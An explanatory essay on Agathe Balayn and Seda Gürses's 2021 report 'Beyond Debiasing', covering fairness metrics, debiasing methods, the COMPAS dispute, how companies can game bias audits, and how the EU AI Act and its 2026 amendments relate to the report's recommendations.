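# Agathe Balayn's critique of debiasing tools and technocratic AI regulation

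## Who Agathe Balayn is and how debiasing works

Agathe Balayn is a computer scientist who studies the harms that machine learning systems cause and how the people who build them work. In *Beyond Debiasing*, published in September 2021, Balayn and Gürses argued that EU policymakers were relying on debiasing, a technical remedy, for a problem that is mostly social and political. Debiasing means changing a model's training data, training procedure or outputs so that it scores better on a chosen measure of fairness. They argued that it suits only narrow applications, and that a law that depends on it leaves the companies supplying AI systems to decide what counts as discrimination. They called the policymakers' approach "technocentric" because it treats a social problem as a flaw in a technical design (press coverage used "technocratic").

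Her co-author, Seda Gürses, works at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, commissioned and reviewed the report but did not adopt it as its own position.

### Career

Balayn had built debiasing methods before she criticised them. Her master's thesis at TU Delft, *On the fairness of crowdsourced training data and Machine Learning models* (Balayn, 2018), is about software that detects toxic sentences. She wrote it with IBM's Center for Advanced Studies in the Benelux. Developers of such software usually pay several people to rate each sentence and then keep the majority verdict. If three out of five raters find a sentence harmless, developers label it harmless and discard the other two ratings. Balayn considered a model fair if it could reproduce every rater's own judgement, and she devised a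 way to measure this. In her experiments, models became fairer to minority opinions when she trained them on the individual ratings, along with information about each rater, and changed the mix of examples in the data.

Her doctorate, also at Delft, shifted her focus from the methods to the people using them. In *On developers' practices for hazard diagnosis in machine learning systems*, Balayn (2023) used "hazard" to mean the risk of a harm that has not yet happened, and traced hazards back to developers' ordinary decisions. In one of her examples, a developer working on a system that allocates welfare benefits cleans the data by deleting every record with a missing value, which removes most of the data about one part of the population. The system then makes more errors about those people, and if nobody checks its results, some of them may lose benefits they are owed. She defended the thesis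 in October 2023 and graduated cum laude.

Balayn worked on the EDRi report in the middle of that doctorate, as a consultant from January to August 2021, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*. She continued working with Gürses during two postdoctoral periods at Delft (April to August 2023 and March to October 2024). The second included a close study of the companies and components behind computer vision for pig farming. As a visiting researcher at the software company ServiceNow, she also worked on an interview study with 72 people from different points in the machine learning supply chain. In October 2024 she joined Microsoft Research in New York, where she studied how organisations evaluate systems based on large language models.

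She has since moved again. Wilking introduced her in *Studying AI in Practice* (September 2026) as a postdoctoral researcher in Jat Singh's Compliant and Accountable Systems group at RC Trust, a German research centre. There she is starting to study how the people who write technical standards for AI understand its supply chains.

### Models, training data and labels

A machine learning model is a set of equations whose numbers come from examples, rather than a set of decision rules that a programmer writes by hand. A bank that wants software to assess loan applications, for instance, starts with a table of past applicants. Each row describes one applicant, with columns for facts such as income, age and credit history. Each row also has a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Here, the label records whether the person repaid.

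Most of these rows become the training data. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers in the equations until the model's answers match as many of the labels as possible. The developers keep the remaining rows as a test set, which they use to measure how often the model is right about people it wasn't trained on. The bank can then enter the data of a new applicant, whose label nobody knows yet, and the model returns an answer. Balayn and Gürses call that answer the "output" and its effect on the person, good or bad, the "outcome".

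Models make mistakes, and fairness research depends on telling the types of mistake apart. For a loan model there are four possible results:

| | Applicant would repay | Applicant would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| Model approves | True positive | False positive |
| Model rejects | False negative | True negative |

### Step one: choosing a fairness metric

Balayn and Gürses describe debiasing as a process that starts with choosing a fairness metric, a number that compares how a model treats different groups or similar individuals. The metric represents what the outputs would ideally look like. The developer then picks a method for pushing the model towards that ideal.

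Most metrics need a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the developer wants to check for unequal treatment. This is usually gender or ethnic origin, though for loans it might be age or marital status. Group metrics sort people by this attribute and compare the results for each group.

The loan example in *Beyond Debiasing* shows the simplest case. Suppose 200 men and 170 women apply, and the model approves 100 of the men and 70 of the women. The approval rates are:

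- men: 100 / 200 = 0.50, or 50%
- women: 70 / 170 = 0.41, or 41%

Two common measures combine these rates into one number. Disparate impact is the women's rate divided by the men's, 0.41 / 0.50 = 0.82, and equal rates would give 1. Statistical parity is the difference, 0.50 − 0.41 = 0.09, and equal rates would give 0. Women do worse by both measures. The model would have to approve 15 more women, 85 in all, to make the two rates equal.

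An approval rate counts everyone the model approves, whether or not they would repay, so the formula is:

approval rate = (true positives + false positives) / size of the group

If 80 of the 100 approved men would repay and 20 would not, the rate is (80 + 20) / 200. *Beyond Debiasing* mistakenly has "false negatives" in this formula. It should have "false positives", since a false negative is a person the model turned down. The mistake does not affect the worked figures. These metrics are easy to calculate because the developer needs only the model's decisions and each applicant's group, and does not have to know who would have repaid.

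Other group metrics compare errors, and for those the developer does need correct labels. Balayn and Gürses illustrate them with software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, where a "positive" is a high-risk label. Predictive parity checks whether, among people labelled high-risk, the same share of each group went on to reoffend. That share is true positives / (true positives + false positives). Error rate balance checks whether, among people who did not reoffend, the same share of each group was wrongly labelled high-risk. That share is false positives / (false positives + true negatives). A judge may want the first ratio, to know how far to trust a high-risk label, whereas a defendant who will not reoffend wants the second, to know the chance of getting that label anyway.

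Group metrics don't measure who within each group gets the loan. A bank could satisfy statistical parity perfectly by approving equal shares of men and women, even if it picked the men at random and the women by their likelihood of repaying. Individual metrics compare people. The strictest version, which researchers call causal discrimination, requires the same output for any two people who are identical except for their protected attribute. A developer can test this by changing only the gender in an application and running the model again. A looser version, fairness through awareness, requires similar treatment for similar people, and the person checking the model has to define "similar".

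Causal metrics, which are a separate family from "causal discrimination" despite the similar name, deal with why a gap exists. In university admissions, for example, gender might affect admission directly, through discrimination in past decisions, or indirectly, because women and men apply to different departments and some departments reject more of their applicants. To use a causal metric, someone has to diagram these influences and judge whether each path is acceptable. Unequal admission rates may be fair if applicants of one gender freely prefer the competitive departments, but Balayn and Gürses would count the same rates as unfair if stereotypes or peer pressure steered them there. Drawing such a diagram requires a lot of knowledge about the setting, and in 2021 they considered causal metrics "nearly impossible to use" in practice.

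Calculating any of these metrics is a bias audit, and debiasing is the attempt to improve the resulting score.

### Step two: changing the data, the training or the outputs

A developer can debias a model before training by altering the data, during training by altering the procedure, or after training by altering the model's outputs. Access often determines which method they use. Someone who has the training data may prefer to correct it early, while someone working with a finished model may only be able to change its outputs.

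The obvious way to alter the data is to delete the protected attribute, such as gender, so that the model cannot use it directly. This often fails to prevent unequal treatment, because other columns carry the same information. Where housing is segregated, for instance, a neighbourhood is a good proxy for race. Deleting the column also makes the model harder to audit, since nobody can then compare the groups.

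Researchers therefore turned to methods that keep the records but change their balance. Balayn and Gürses work through another loan dataset, in which the label records whether the bank approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. The bank approved 300 of 1,500 women (20%) and 900 of 3,000 men (30%), so disparate impact is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. The developer then duplicates the records of 100 women who got a loan. This raises the women's approval rate to 400 of 1,600, or 25%, and disparate impact to 0.83.

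Their example ends there, but simple algebra gives the number of copies needed for equal rates. Each copy adds one to both the approved women and the total, so with x copies the women's rate is (300 + x) / (1,500 + x). Setting this equal to 0.30 gives 0.7x = 150, or x of about 214.

Copying is one option among several. The developer could delete some approved men, or switch the labels of some refused women to "approved":

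| Change to the data | Women approved | Men approved | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 of 1,500 | 900 of 3,000 | 0.67 |
| Copy 100 approved women | 400 of 1,600 | 900 of 3,000 | 0.83 |
| Copy 214 approved women | 514 of 1,714 | 900 of 3,000 | 1.00 |
| Delete 200 approved men | 300 of 1,500 | 700 of 2,800 | 0.80 |
| Relabel 150 refused women | 450 of 1,500 | 900 of 3,000 | 1.00 |

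When developers switch labels, they usually choose borderline cases so that they lose as little accuracy as possible. All of these figures describe the training data. A model trained on the altered table is more likely to have a disparate impact near 1, but developers have to measure its outputs to find out.

For photographs and text, developers collect or create more examples because there is no table to rebalance. After outside researchers published race and gender errors in several companies' facial analysis software, those companies gathered photographs of more varied faces. Toxicity detectors, the subject of Balayn's master's thesis, have tended to flag harmless sentences that mention certain identities, such as "I am a gay man". One remedy is to add sentences until each identity term appears in a balanced mix of toxic and harmless examples.

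Debiasing during training leaves the data alone and changes what the algorithm tries to achieve. Ordinary training keeps a running score of the model's errors and adjusts the model to make that score smaller. A developer can add the fairness metric to the score, which in a simple version looks like this:

score = prediction errors + λ × (gap between the groups' approval rates)

The developer sets the weight λ. At zero, training proceeds as usual. The higher the value, the more prediction errors training allows in order to narrow the gap. Some methods impose a fixed limit on the gap instead. Others use adversarial learning, in which a second model predicts the protected attribute from the first model's internal representation of each person, and training continues until those predictions are little better than chance.

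The remaining option is to leave the model as it is and correct its answers. In Balayn and Gürses's example, a model scores each applicant between 0 and 1 for likelihood of repaying, and the bank approves anyone above 0.5. The bank therefore approves 150 of 300 women and 300 of 500 men, so disparate impact is 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83. The model is least certain about applicants who score between 0.4 and 0.6. If the developer rejects 50 men chosen at random from those who only just passed, the men's approval rate drops to 250 / 500, the same as the women's, and disparate impact rises to 1. Approving 30 more women instead would have the same effect on the metric.

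### Fairness toolkits

Developers seldom have to program any of this from scratch, because fairness toolkits package the metrics and debiasing methods as ready-made software. The toolkits Balayn and Gürses list include IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn and the University of Chicago's Aequitas, which all supply Python code. Google's What-If Tool uses charts to let developers explore different metrics across several protected attributes and their combinations. Developers still have to choose the metric, and the toolkits vary in how much they help with that choice.

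## Why equal scores do not amount to fair treatment

Nearly every fairness metric treats equal approval rates or equal error rates as the ideal. Balayn and Gürses attribute this to convenience. A developer can check for equal rates without knowing anything about the setting, whereas a target such as twice the approval rate for one group would have to be justified. They object that a model can equalize these rates without treating anyone better.

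In Balayn and Gürses's example of output debiasing, the developer equalises the approval rates by turning down 50 men who scored above the bank's cut-off, and no woman gains a loan. Balayn and Gürses use the example only to explain the method and do not comment on who benefits. Something similar can happen with error rates, since a developer can equalise them by removing training data about the group that the model handles best until it does worse on that group too.

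Equal scores may not help a disadvantaged group even when the group gets more. Balayn and Gürses point out that people who receive loans they cannot repay may end up worse off. They also describe a recruitment platform that sends an online test to equal shares of disabled and non-disabled job seekers. This satisfies the fairness metric, but blind applicants cannot fill in the test.

Individual metrics, which measure whether similar people are treated similarly, also miss some kinds of unfairness. A university could reject every well-qualified applicant from one field of study and still satisfy these metrics. They also don't account for qualifications being harder for some people to obtain than for others.

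### COMPAS and the conflict between metrics

A developer who accepts equality as the goal still has to decide what to equalise. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, Northpointe's software for scoring US defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and reported that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe considered the software unbiased because its overall error rate was similar for both groups.

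Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the same data to show how both sides could be right about the numbers. A given COMPAS score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Yet among those who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants had a high-risk label, against 23% of white defendants. She traced the gap to a difference in the groups themselves: 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. The link is a formula that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

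FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk label.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk label.

Predictive parity means equal PPVs, and error rate balance means equal false positive rates.

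The formula comes from simple counting. Take a group of 1,000 people, half of whom reoffend, and a model with a PPV of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3. The model catches 70% of the 500 reoffenders, which is 350 people. Those 350 make up only 70% of everyone with a high-risk label, so another 150 people have the label wrongly. They all come from the 500 who do not reoffend, and 150 / 500 is 30%. Now apply a model with the same PPV and false negative rate to a group in which 30% reoffend:

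| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 350 | 210 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

The developer could bring group A's false positive rate down to 12.9% while keeping the PPV at 0.7, but the group's false negative rate would have to rise from 30% to 70%.

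COMPAS fits this pattern. Chouldechova's rounded figures imply a PPV of about 62% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so the software came close to predictive parity, but its false positive rate was almost twice as high for Black defendants. She also worked out that if a high-risk label leads to jail and a low-risk label does not, a Black defendant who would not reoffend is about twice as likely to be jailed as a white defendant who would not.

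The conflict arises only if the groups have different base rates and the model makes mistakes. If base rates are equal, the formula gives both groups the same false positive rate, and if prediction is perfect, that rate is zero for both. Balayn and Gürses omit these conditions, so they state the result too broadly. They write that only one of the parity metrics in the reoffending example can hold, but groups A and B match on both PPV and false negative rate. The theorem rules out exact equality on those two measures and the false positive rate together. Since base rates often differ and real models make mistakes, the omission matters less in practice than in theory.

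Chouldechova called fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, but she wanted to keep risk scores and test them for the specific setting where courts use them. Balayn and Gürses instead think that when several metrics matter and cannot all be satisfied at once, developers should either revise the requirements or question whether to deploy the system at all.

### Is approximate fairness enough?

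Few developers need two rates to match exactly. For *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues counted the combinations of PPV, false negative rate and false positive rate that satisfy the formula for two groups, in steps of one percentage point. Combinations with no difference between the groups existed only where the base rates were equal, but many existed when each measure could differ by up to five points, as long as the base rates were less than about 20 points apart. They note that base rate gaps of 10 to 15 points are common.

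Groups A and B are 20 points apart, at the edge of that range. If the model's PPV were 0.9 instead of 0.7, with the same false negative rate, their false positive rates would be 7.8% and 3.3%, which is within five points. A non-reoffender in group A would still be 2.3 times as likely as one in group B to be labeled high-risk, the same ratio as before. Far fewer people would be wrongly labeled high-risk, which is a real improvement, but a tolerance in percentage points can make a large relative gap look small.

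Bell and colleagues then searched five real datasets for selections of people that would meet all three limits. In loan data from Taiwan, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, a fair selection existed no matter what share of customers was selected. They found none in data from a German-language exam in Ukraine, where 27% of rural students and 9% of urban students had the outcome being predicted. The search used the actual outcomes, so it could show that a fair selection existed but not that a developer could train a model to find it.

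Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) provide better evidence about trained models in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. According to Bell and colleagues, the paper's method found models for four public policy problems that were fair on false negative rates without sacrificing positive predictive value (PPV). This counts against Balayn and Gürses's view that debiasing often reduces accuracy, at least where an agency is choosing a limited number of people to help. But Rodolfa and his co-authors wrote that fairness also depends on how people act on the predictions and on inequalities that a model does not create.

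So the conflict between metrics is often milder than Balayn and Gürses suggest. But someone still has to choose the metrics and the tolerance, and researchers have not agreed how. In April 2026, de Bodt, Mulders and colleagues listed 19 fairness criteria in *Fairness in machine learning* and found no agreed guidelines that covered the different types of machine learning.

### The groups behind the numbers

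All these calculations start by sorting people into groups. Many databases store gender as one of two fixed values, so a developer can compare men with women, find no gap, and never notice that the system fails non-binary people. Race is harder to record because it has several dimensions, and most datasets capture only a few of them. Developers of image software often have no record of race and use skin colour instead. Balayn and Gürses warn that debiasing for one may not remove bias in the other. Bias audits can also miss groups that nobody thought to check. Uber's facial recognition locked some transgender drivers out of its app, which audits had not identified as a problem.

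Checking one attribute at a time can hide large disparities between subgroups. Suppose a bank approves 180 of 400 white men, 220 of 400 white women, 70 of 100 Black men and 30 of 100 Black women. The approval rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, but 30% for Black women.

The usual technical answer is to treat each combination of attributes as its own group. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a metric for comparing such subgroups, with EU discrimination law in mind. Michael Kearns and colleagues went further with a method for checking exponentially many subgroups. Balayn and Gürses object that audits on this scale are hard to compute, and that a company could define the groups after seeing the results to make its scores look fair.

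They also think the approach misunderstands intersectionality. Scholars and activists developed that concept to show how institutions overlook discrimination against Black women because they understand racism through Black men's experience and sexism through white women's. On this view, Black women face a different form of discrimination, which arises in particular encounters and institutions, and a table of subgroup rates reduces it to a difference in degree.

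Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had a more modest purpose than this criticism implies. They describe their metric as statistical evidence, in a passage that Balayn and Gürses quote, and leave judges to decide which groups to compare and how large a gap is illegal. This is a good but incomplete answer. A judge who sees the 30% figure can ask how the bank treated those women, and without the figure might never know to ask. The criticism applies more strongly to a company that presents equal subgroup scores as proof that it does not discriminate.

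### What happens after the output

Fairness metrics measure a model's outputs, but a person often decides how to act on them. Not all judges follow recidivism scores, and not all doctors follow software that reads X-rays. A judge can therefore make biased decisions from unbiased scores, or correct for biased scores. Someone could monitor the judges' decisions too, but Balayn and Gürses expect this to be difficult and worry about the surveillance it would involve.

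Some outcomes affect people the model never assessed. A navigation app may give all its drivers similar travel times while causing heavy traffic on the roads it recommends. In other cases, the purpose of the system is the problem. If the police use facial recognition to target a minority, making it more accurate for that minority helps the police target them.

Changing the outputs may also leave the cause of an inequality in place. In Balayn and Gürses's example, a university that debiases its admissions could admit equal numbers of men and women by taking more women in the subjects they already tend to choose, while leaving them a small minority in every other subject. Similarly, a social network could delete the same share of posts from every group of users, but its news feed might still rank minority users' posts lower because it orders posts by engagement.

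A system can also lose its good score after the test. Developers often shrink a finished model so that it runs faster or uses less memory, and this can change how fairly it treats different groups. Many also fine-tune a model that someone else has trained, which means training it further on their own data. This can introduce bias even if the original model and its data passed every check. Once the system is in use, a government may install different cameras from the ones that produced the training photographs, or the population may change. A lender's own refusals also affect its later data because, as de Bodt and colleagues note, applicants who never got a loan are underrepresented in records of who repaid.

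In 2021 Balayn and Gürses knew of no principled method for dealing with bias that appears only after deployment. They called for constant monitoring, independent bias audits as a first screening for the most obvious problems, and a broader evaluation of the whole system.

### Building fairness rules into databases

Balayn was proposing a technical remedy of her own at the time. In May 2021, four months before the EDRi report, Balayn, Lofi and Houben published *Managing bias and unfairness in data for decision support*, a survey of research on bias across computer science. They focused especially on data management, the field that deals with how organisations store, clean and combine data. They searched the field's main journals and conferences and found only 34 papers on bias in decision-making systems, 17 of them full-length, whereas fields such as machine learning had produced hundreds.

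Most of the research Balayn and colleagues found dealt with defining metrics and adjusting models. Far less covered the stages before and after, such as setting a system's requirements, designing its database, and testing and maintaining it. They were particularly concerned about routine data work, whose effect on bias hardly anyone had studied. Deleting unusual records can remove much of a minority group, as in the welfare example from Balayn's thesis, and filling in missing values can skew the data towards one group.

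Balayn and colleagues proposed making fairness a rule that the database itself checks. Database software can already enforce rules about what it stores, such as refusing a loan record with no applicant. Developers would agree on fairness requirements before building anything, then turn them into similar rules, for instance about the share of approvals in each group. If the training data broke a rule, the software would warn the developers or stop them from training the model. They could then correct the data. If no correction could satisfy all the requirements at once, they should change the requirements or abandon the system. The checks would continue after deployment, and if one failed, a person would make the decision or the developers would retrain the model.

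This was a research agenda, and they called its expected benefits an intuition. Some of the obstacles they listed were practical. The checks could be slow, and those based on error rates need a model's predictions as well as the stored data. Other obstacles were matters of judgement. A rule to protect young Black men, for example, needs an age limit, and a limit of 23 will reveal different biases from a limit of 25. According to AIhub's *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026), measuring data bias in a way that suits the task and correcting it with formal guarantees is still an open challenge.

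The proposed database rules are compatible with the EDRi report when used as a tool by developers who already have a sound reason to build a system. The two seem to conflict because Balayn and colleagues call data the main source of bias, while Balayn and Gürses criticise policymakers for concentrating on data. But in their survey, Balayn and colleagues also warn that an unbiased training set does not guarantee an unbiased system, and Balayn and Gürses criticise EU policy documents for assuming that it does. Both works call for monitoring after deployment and accept that some systems should not go ahead.

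The rules would not meet the critique's wider objections, because they need fixed categories for race and gender and cannot detect harm to people who are not in the data. The survey's test for abandoning a system is also narrower. It depends on whether the requirements contradict each other, so police facial recognition could pass it and still be harmful.

The clearest disagreement between the two works is over whether harms can be foreseen. Both discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages on Twitter within a day of its release in 2016. Balayn and colleagues include Tay in a list of failures and say many of them "could have been foreseen" if fairness had been a central design goal. Balayn and Gürses use Tay as an example of the harms that developers tend to discover only after release, and doubt that anyone could predict them all.

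## Why the report opposed leaving discrimination to AI providers

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's first general law on artificial intelligence. Five months later Balayn and Gürses compared the proposal with five other European policy documents to find out what policymakers thought caused discrimination by AI and what they planned to do about it.

The other five were the Commission's White Paper on AI, its anti-racism action plan, conclusions on AI and fundamental rights from the presidency of the Council of the EU, a report on data quality from the EU's fundamental rights agency, and a document from the Council of Europe. Balayn and Gürses describe all six as EU documents, but the Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU.

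Every document mentions discrimination, but few define it. Some policymakers wrote about "structural inequalities" or "equal access" to services, as if these were the same thing. The vagueness matters because a fairness metric can reveal a gap in a bank's approval rates, but not the unequal schooling or wages that may have caused it. Without a definition, nobody can judge whether debiasing would solve the problem policymakers had in mind.

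Policymakers mostly attributed discrimination by AI systems to the data. The White Paper's example is a system that works less well for women because its developers trained it mainly on data from men. Policymakers therefore usually proposed better data, but no document explained how a developer would know that a dataset was good enough. Balayn and Gürses add that people disagree about what the ideal data would look like, so every dataset is biased from someone's point of view.

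The report's tables show a more varied picture than its summary suggests. The White Paper also called for human oversight and repeated assessments, and the Council of Europe blamed companies' lack of diversity and algorithms that pursue profit without regard to equality. Technical guidance is also a lot to expect from a white paper, so the complaint that it was missing applies best to the AI Act proposal, which was going to bind companies.

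### How a political choice passes to a company

Balayn and Gürses's central argument is that requiring debiasing can leave political decisions to AI providers. If a law requires the company behind a loan system to correct its bias, the company has to choose between fairness metrics that can conflict and decide how large a gap to accept. If the law specifies neither, the company decides what counts as discrimination and when it has done enough about it.

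The first loan model in *Beyond Debiasing* had a disparate impact of 0.82. A bank that set its minimum at 0.8 could call the model fair, and a bank that set it at 0.9 would have to change the model, but both could say they had followed the law.

The bank also has a stake in the answer. It loses money when borrowers default, while customers lose out when it refuses loans they would have repaid. If it focuses on avoiding defaults, it can reduce its own risk at its customers' expense. Disparate impact may be closer to what the public expects, but equalising approval rates can reduce the bank's profits.

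Balayn and Gürses are less sure who should choose the metrics instead. No metric suits every use, and they cite several studies in which people from different backgrounds disagreed about which metrics should take priority. They suggest that a public authority might be able to make an informed choice, but leave open how it could do so democratically.

EU equality law applies whether a person or a model makes the decision, and a court can find that a system discriminates even if it passed the company's own test. But someone first has to discover the problem. In *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, Xenidis (2025), a specialist in European law, describes how difficult this can be. People whom a Dutch algorithm wrongly flagged for childcare benefit fraud struggled to find out why. In France, campaigners asked a welfare agency for the code behind its risk scores, but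 the agency released only the code of older models, with some variables blacked out.

Xenidis also lists developers' choice of fairness metrics and thresholds among the possible sources of discrimination. This supports a more limited version of Balayn and Gürses's argument, in which companies lack the legal power to define discrimination but their definition often stands because few people can challenge it.

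### How a company can game an audit

A bias audit does little to limit this discretion if the company controls the test. Suppose a bank approves 30 of 100 applicants aged 18 to 24, 60 of 100 aged 25 to 34, and 50 of 100 aged 35 or over. Its score depends on whom it counts as young:

| Definition of "young" | Young applicants approved | Older applicants approved | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
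| Under 25 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 0.55 |
| Under 35 | 90 of 200 (45%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.90 |

The bank can calculate both and publish the second. Balayn and Gürses warn that companies could use similar tricks when choosing the metric, the pass mark and the sample of records. A company could also give outside auditors artificial records or wrong labels. They cite research by Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues on companies that sell CV-screening software and claim it is unbiased. Some of those companies recognised only two genders, and they did not check for discrimination by social class or disability.

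Audits can also be poor without any trickery. Debiasing may delay a product or make it less accurate, and collecting new data costs money. When several companies supply parts of one system, each can leave the problem to the others. Outsiders have trouble doing the audits themselves because they need the company's cooperation. In August 2021, for example, Facebook banned researchers who had been collecting data about its advertising.

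Much of the press coverage focused on this transfer of power. Computer Weekly's *AI cannot be regulated by technical measures alone* quoted at length from the argument about provider discretion. Biometric Update's *AI skeptics to lawmakers* wrongly presented the recommendations as EDRi's own.

In the report's foreword, EDRi policy adviser Sarah Chander wrote that most of the harm AI does to marginalised groups comes from how systems operate amid structural discrimination, and she called for bans on some uses. EDRi's *If AI is the problem, is debiasing the solution?* presents a summary of the report alongside a petition to ban biometric mass surveillance.

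### Biased people and minimum standards

Human decision-makers such as loan officers and judges also discriminate, so even an imperfect model might be an improvement. Some of the policy documents suggested that AI could help institutions make more objective decisions.

Balayn and Gürses argue that models learn from past decisions, so they can copy the prejudices of the people who made those decisions. Human bias can also re-enter when people act on the outputs. A person has options that the software may lack. For example, a loan officer could offer different terms or a different interest rate, while lending software often returns only "approve" or "reject".

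These points show that automation does not remove human bias, but they don't show that a model is worse than the people it replaces, which will vary from case to case. A model is easier to test, since an auditor can run thousands of applications through it. But a biased model can affect every applicant, while a biased loan officer affects only some of them.

Another advantage of technical duties is that regulators can enforce them. An inspector can check whether a bank compared its approval rates, kept records and acted on the results. Checking the bank's contribution to structural discrimination would be much harder.

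Balayn and Gürses call bias audits a necessary policy tool for now, and would accept debiasing as a minimum effort to catch blatant technical problems. They worry that companies will do only the minimum, and later interviews suggest that some developers do treat fairness as a box to tick. This is a good reason to add other duties, but not to drop the technical ones.

### Four wider views of AI

Even a perfect bias audit would have covered only some of the harms that concerned Balayn and Gürses. They offered policymakers four other ways of looking at AI.

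In the **machine learning view**, a task may not suit machine learning at all. Hiring software that learns from a company's past hires looks for similar people, so it may overlook a qualified applicant with an unfamiliar background. A fairness metric calculated from the company's old records would not reveal this, because those records include nobody like that applicant.

The **production view** covers the business of building and running AI. A company that introduces a customer service chatbot saves money whenever a customer doesn't phone the call centre. Debiasing might make the chatbot work equally well for different groups, but customers who need human help, including some disabled people, would still be harmed by losing it. Call centre staff may also lose their jobs to gig workers who train the chatbot at home, on their own computers and with less legal protection.

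The **infrastructural view** is about dependence on the few large companies that own the cloud services, phone systems and models that others use. According to Balayn and Gürses, hundreds of government agencies were using Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service. If a company like Amazon picks one fairness target for such a service, that target applies to every agency using it, whether or not it suits the people the agency deals with.

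The **organisational view** concerns changes within the institutions that adopt these services. When universities moved their teaching online during the pandemic, many came to rely on outside platforms. Balayn and Gürses argue that such universities stop investing in their own systems and replace technical staff with people who manage licences, which makes it hard to return to running their own systems.

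The evidence is thinner for the wider views. Balayn and Gürses say that the production view remains understudied, and they only sketch the last two. The problem in their university example would also exist if the platforms contained no machine learning. But the infrastructural view adds to the argument about discretion by explaining why a customer who dislikes a provider's choice of metric may be unable to change it or go elsewhere.

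### The six recommendations and the AI Act

*Beyond Debiasing* ends with six recommendations to policymakers. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and parts of it resemble what Balayn and Gürses had asked for. The resemblance doesn't show that they influenced the Act, since EDRi and others were also campaigning for changes.

The Act bans a few uses of AI and applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include software for credit scoring, hiring and some police work. Under the Act, the provider is the company that supplies a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

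| Recommendation | Closest provisions in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Define the problem and explain the limits of debiasing | Providers must look for bias and reduce it, but the Act names no metric |
| Limit providers' discretion and support independent audits | Regulators can inspect systems, but most providers assess themselves |
| Cover harms beyond data and algorithms, including harms from producing AI | Providers of general-purpose models must document energy use, but the Act sets no labour standards for data workers |
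| Let affected people contest systems and seek redress | People can complain and ask for explanations, but cannot trigger an audit |
| Address Big Tech's control of computing infrastructure | The most powerful general-purpose models carry extra duties, but the Act does not limit who controls the infrastructure |
| Protect organisations that adopt AI and hold them accountable | Deployers have duties of their own, and providers must give them instructions |

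Article 10, on data, is closest to the approach that Balayn and Gürses criticised. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take "appropriate" measures against them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The 2021 proposal did not include "as far as possible" and so required complete and error-free data, which no developer could have provided.

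The Act doesn't specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Technical standards may supply some detail, but otherwise the provider decides. For most high-risk uses outside biometrics, the provider also certifies its own compliance. Regulators can request the provider's data and documents, which limits its discretion, but the arrangement Balayn and Gürses objected to largely remains.

The AI Act's bans are closer to what the report called for, which included a ban on AI that revives discredited science, such as systems that supposedly detect sexuality or criminality from a photograph. Article 5 prohibits using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions or sexual orientation, and predicting crimes solely from someone's profile or personality. It also bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. However, Xenidis notes that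 the police have wide exceptions to the rules on facial recognition.

Article 27 requires fundamental rights impact assessments, which address the complaint that policymakers ignored how organisations use AI. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that score customers for credit, must work out which groups it could harm and what they will do if it does. Most private employers that use hiring software are exempt. The deployer carries out the assessment itself and sends the results to a regulator, so it is not an independent audit.

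The Act also gave some rights to people affected by a system. Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a regulator. For most kinds of high-risk system, Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when a deployer relies on the system to make a decision that significantly harms them. A rejected loan applicant could learn what part the model played, but not how it treated other applicants, which they would need to know to detect a gap between groups.

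Many of these duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 10 and 27. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Omnibus also added bans on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) dates to 2 December 2026.

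The European Parliament described the Omnibus in a press release, *AI Act* (2026), as a simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act over-regulates, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and had merely bought time. For someone who shares Balayn and Gürses's concerns, the delay itself is a substantial change, because even the minimum technical duties will take effect later.

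### Who may hold sensitive data

Balayn and Gürses want independent bias audits, but they also want "hard limits" on access to the sensitive data that audits often need, such as applicants' ethnic origin. These demands conflict less over gender and age, because EU data protection law does not give those two characteristics the special protection it gives to ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation.

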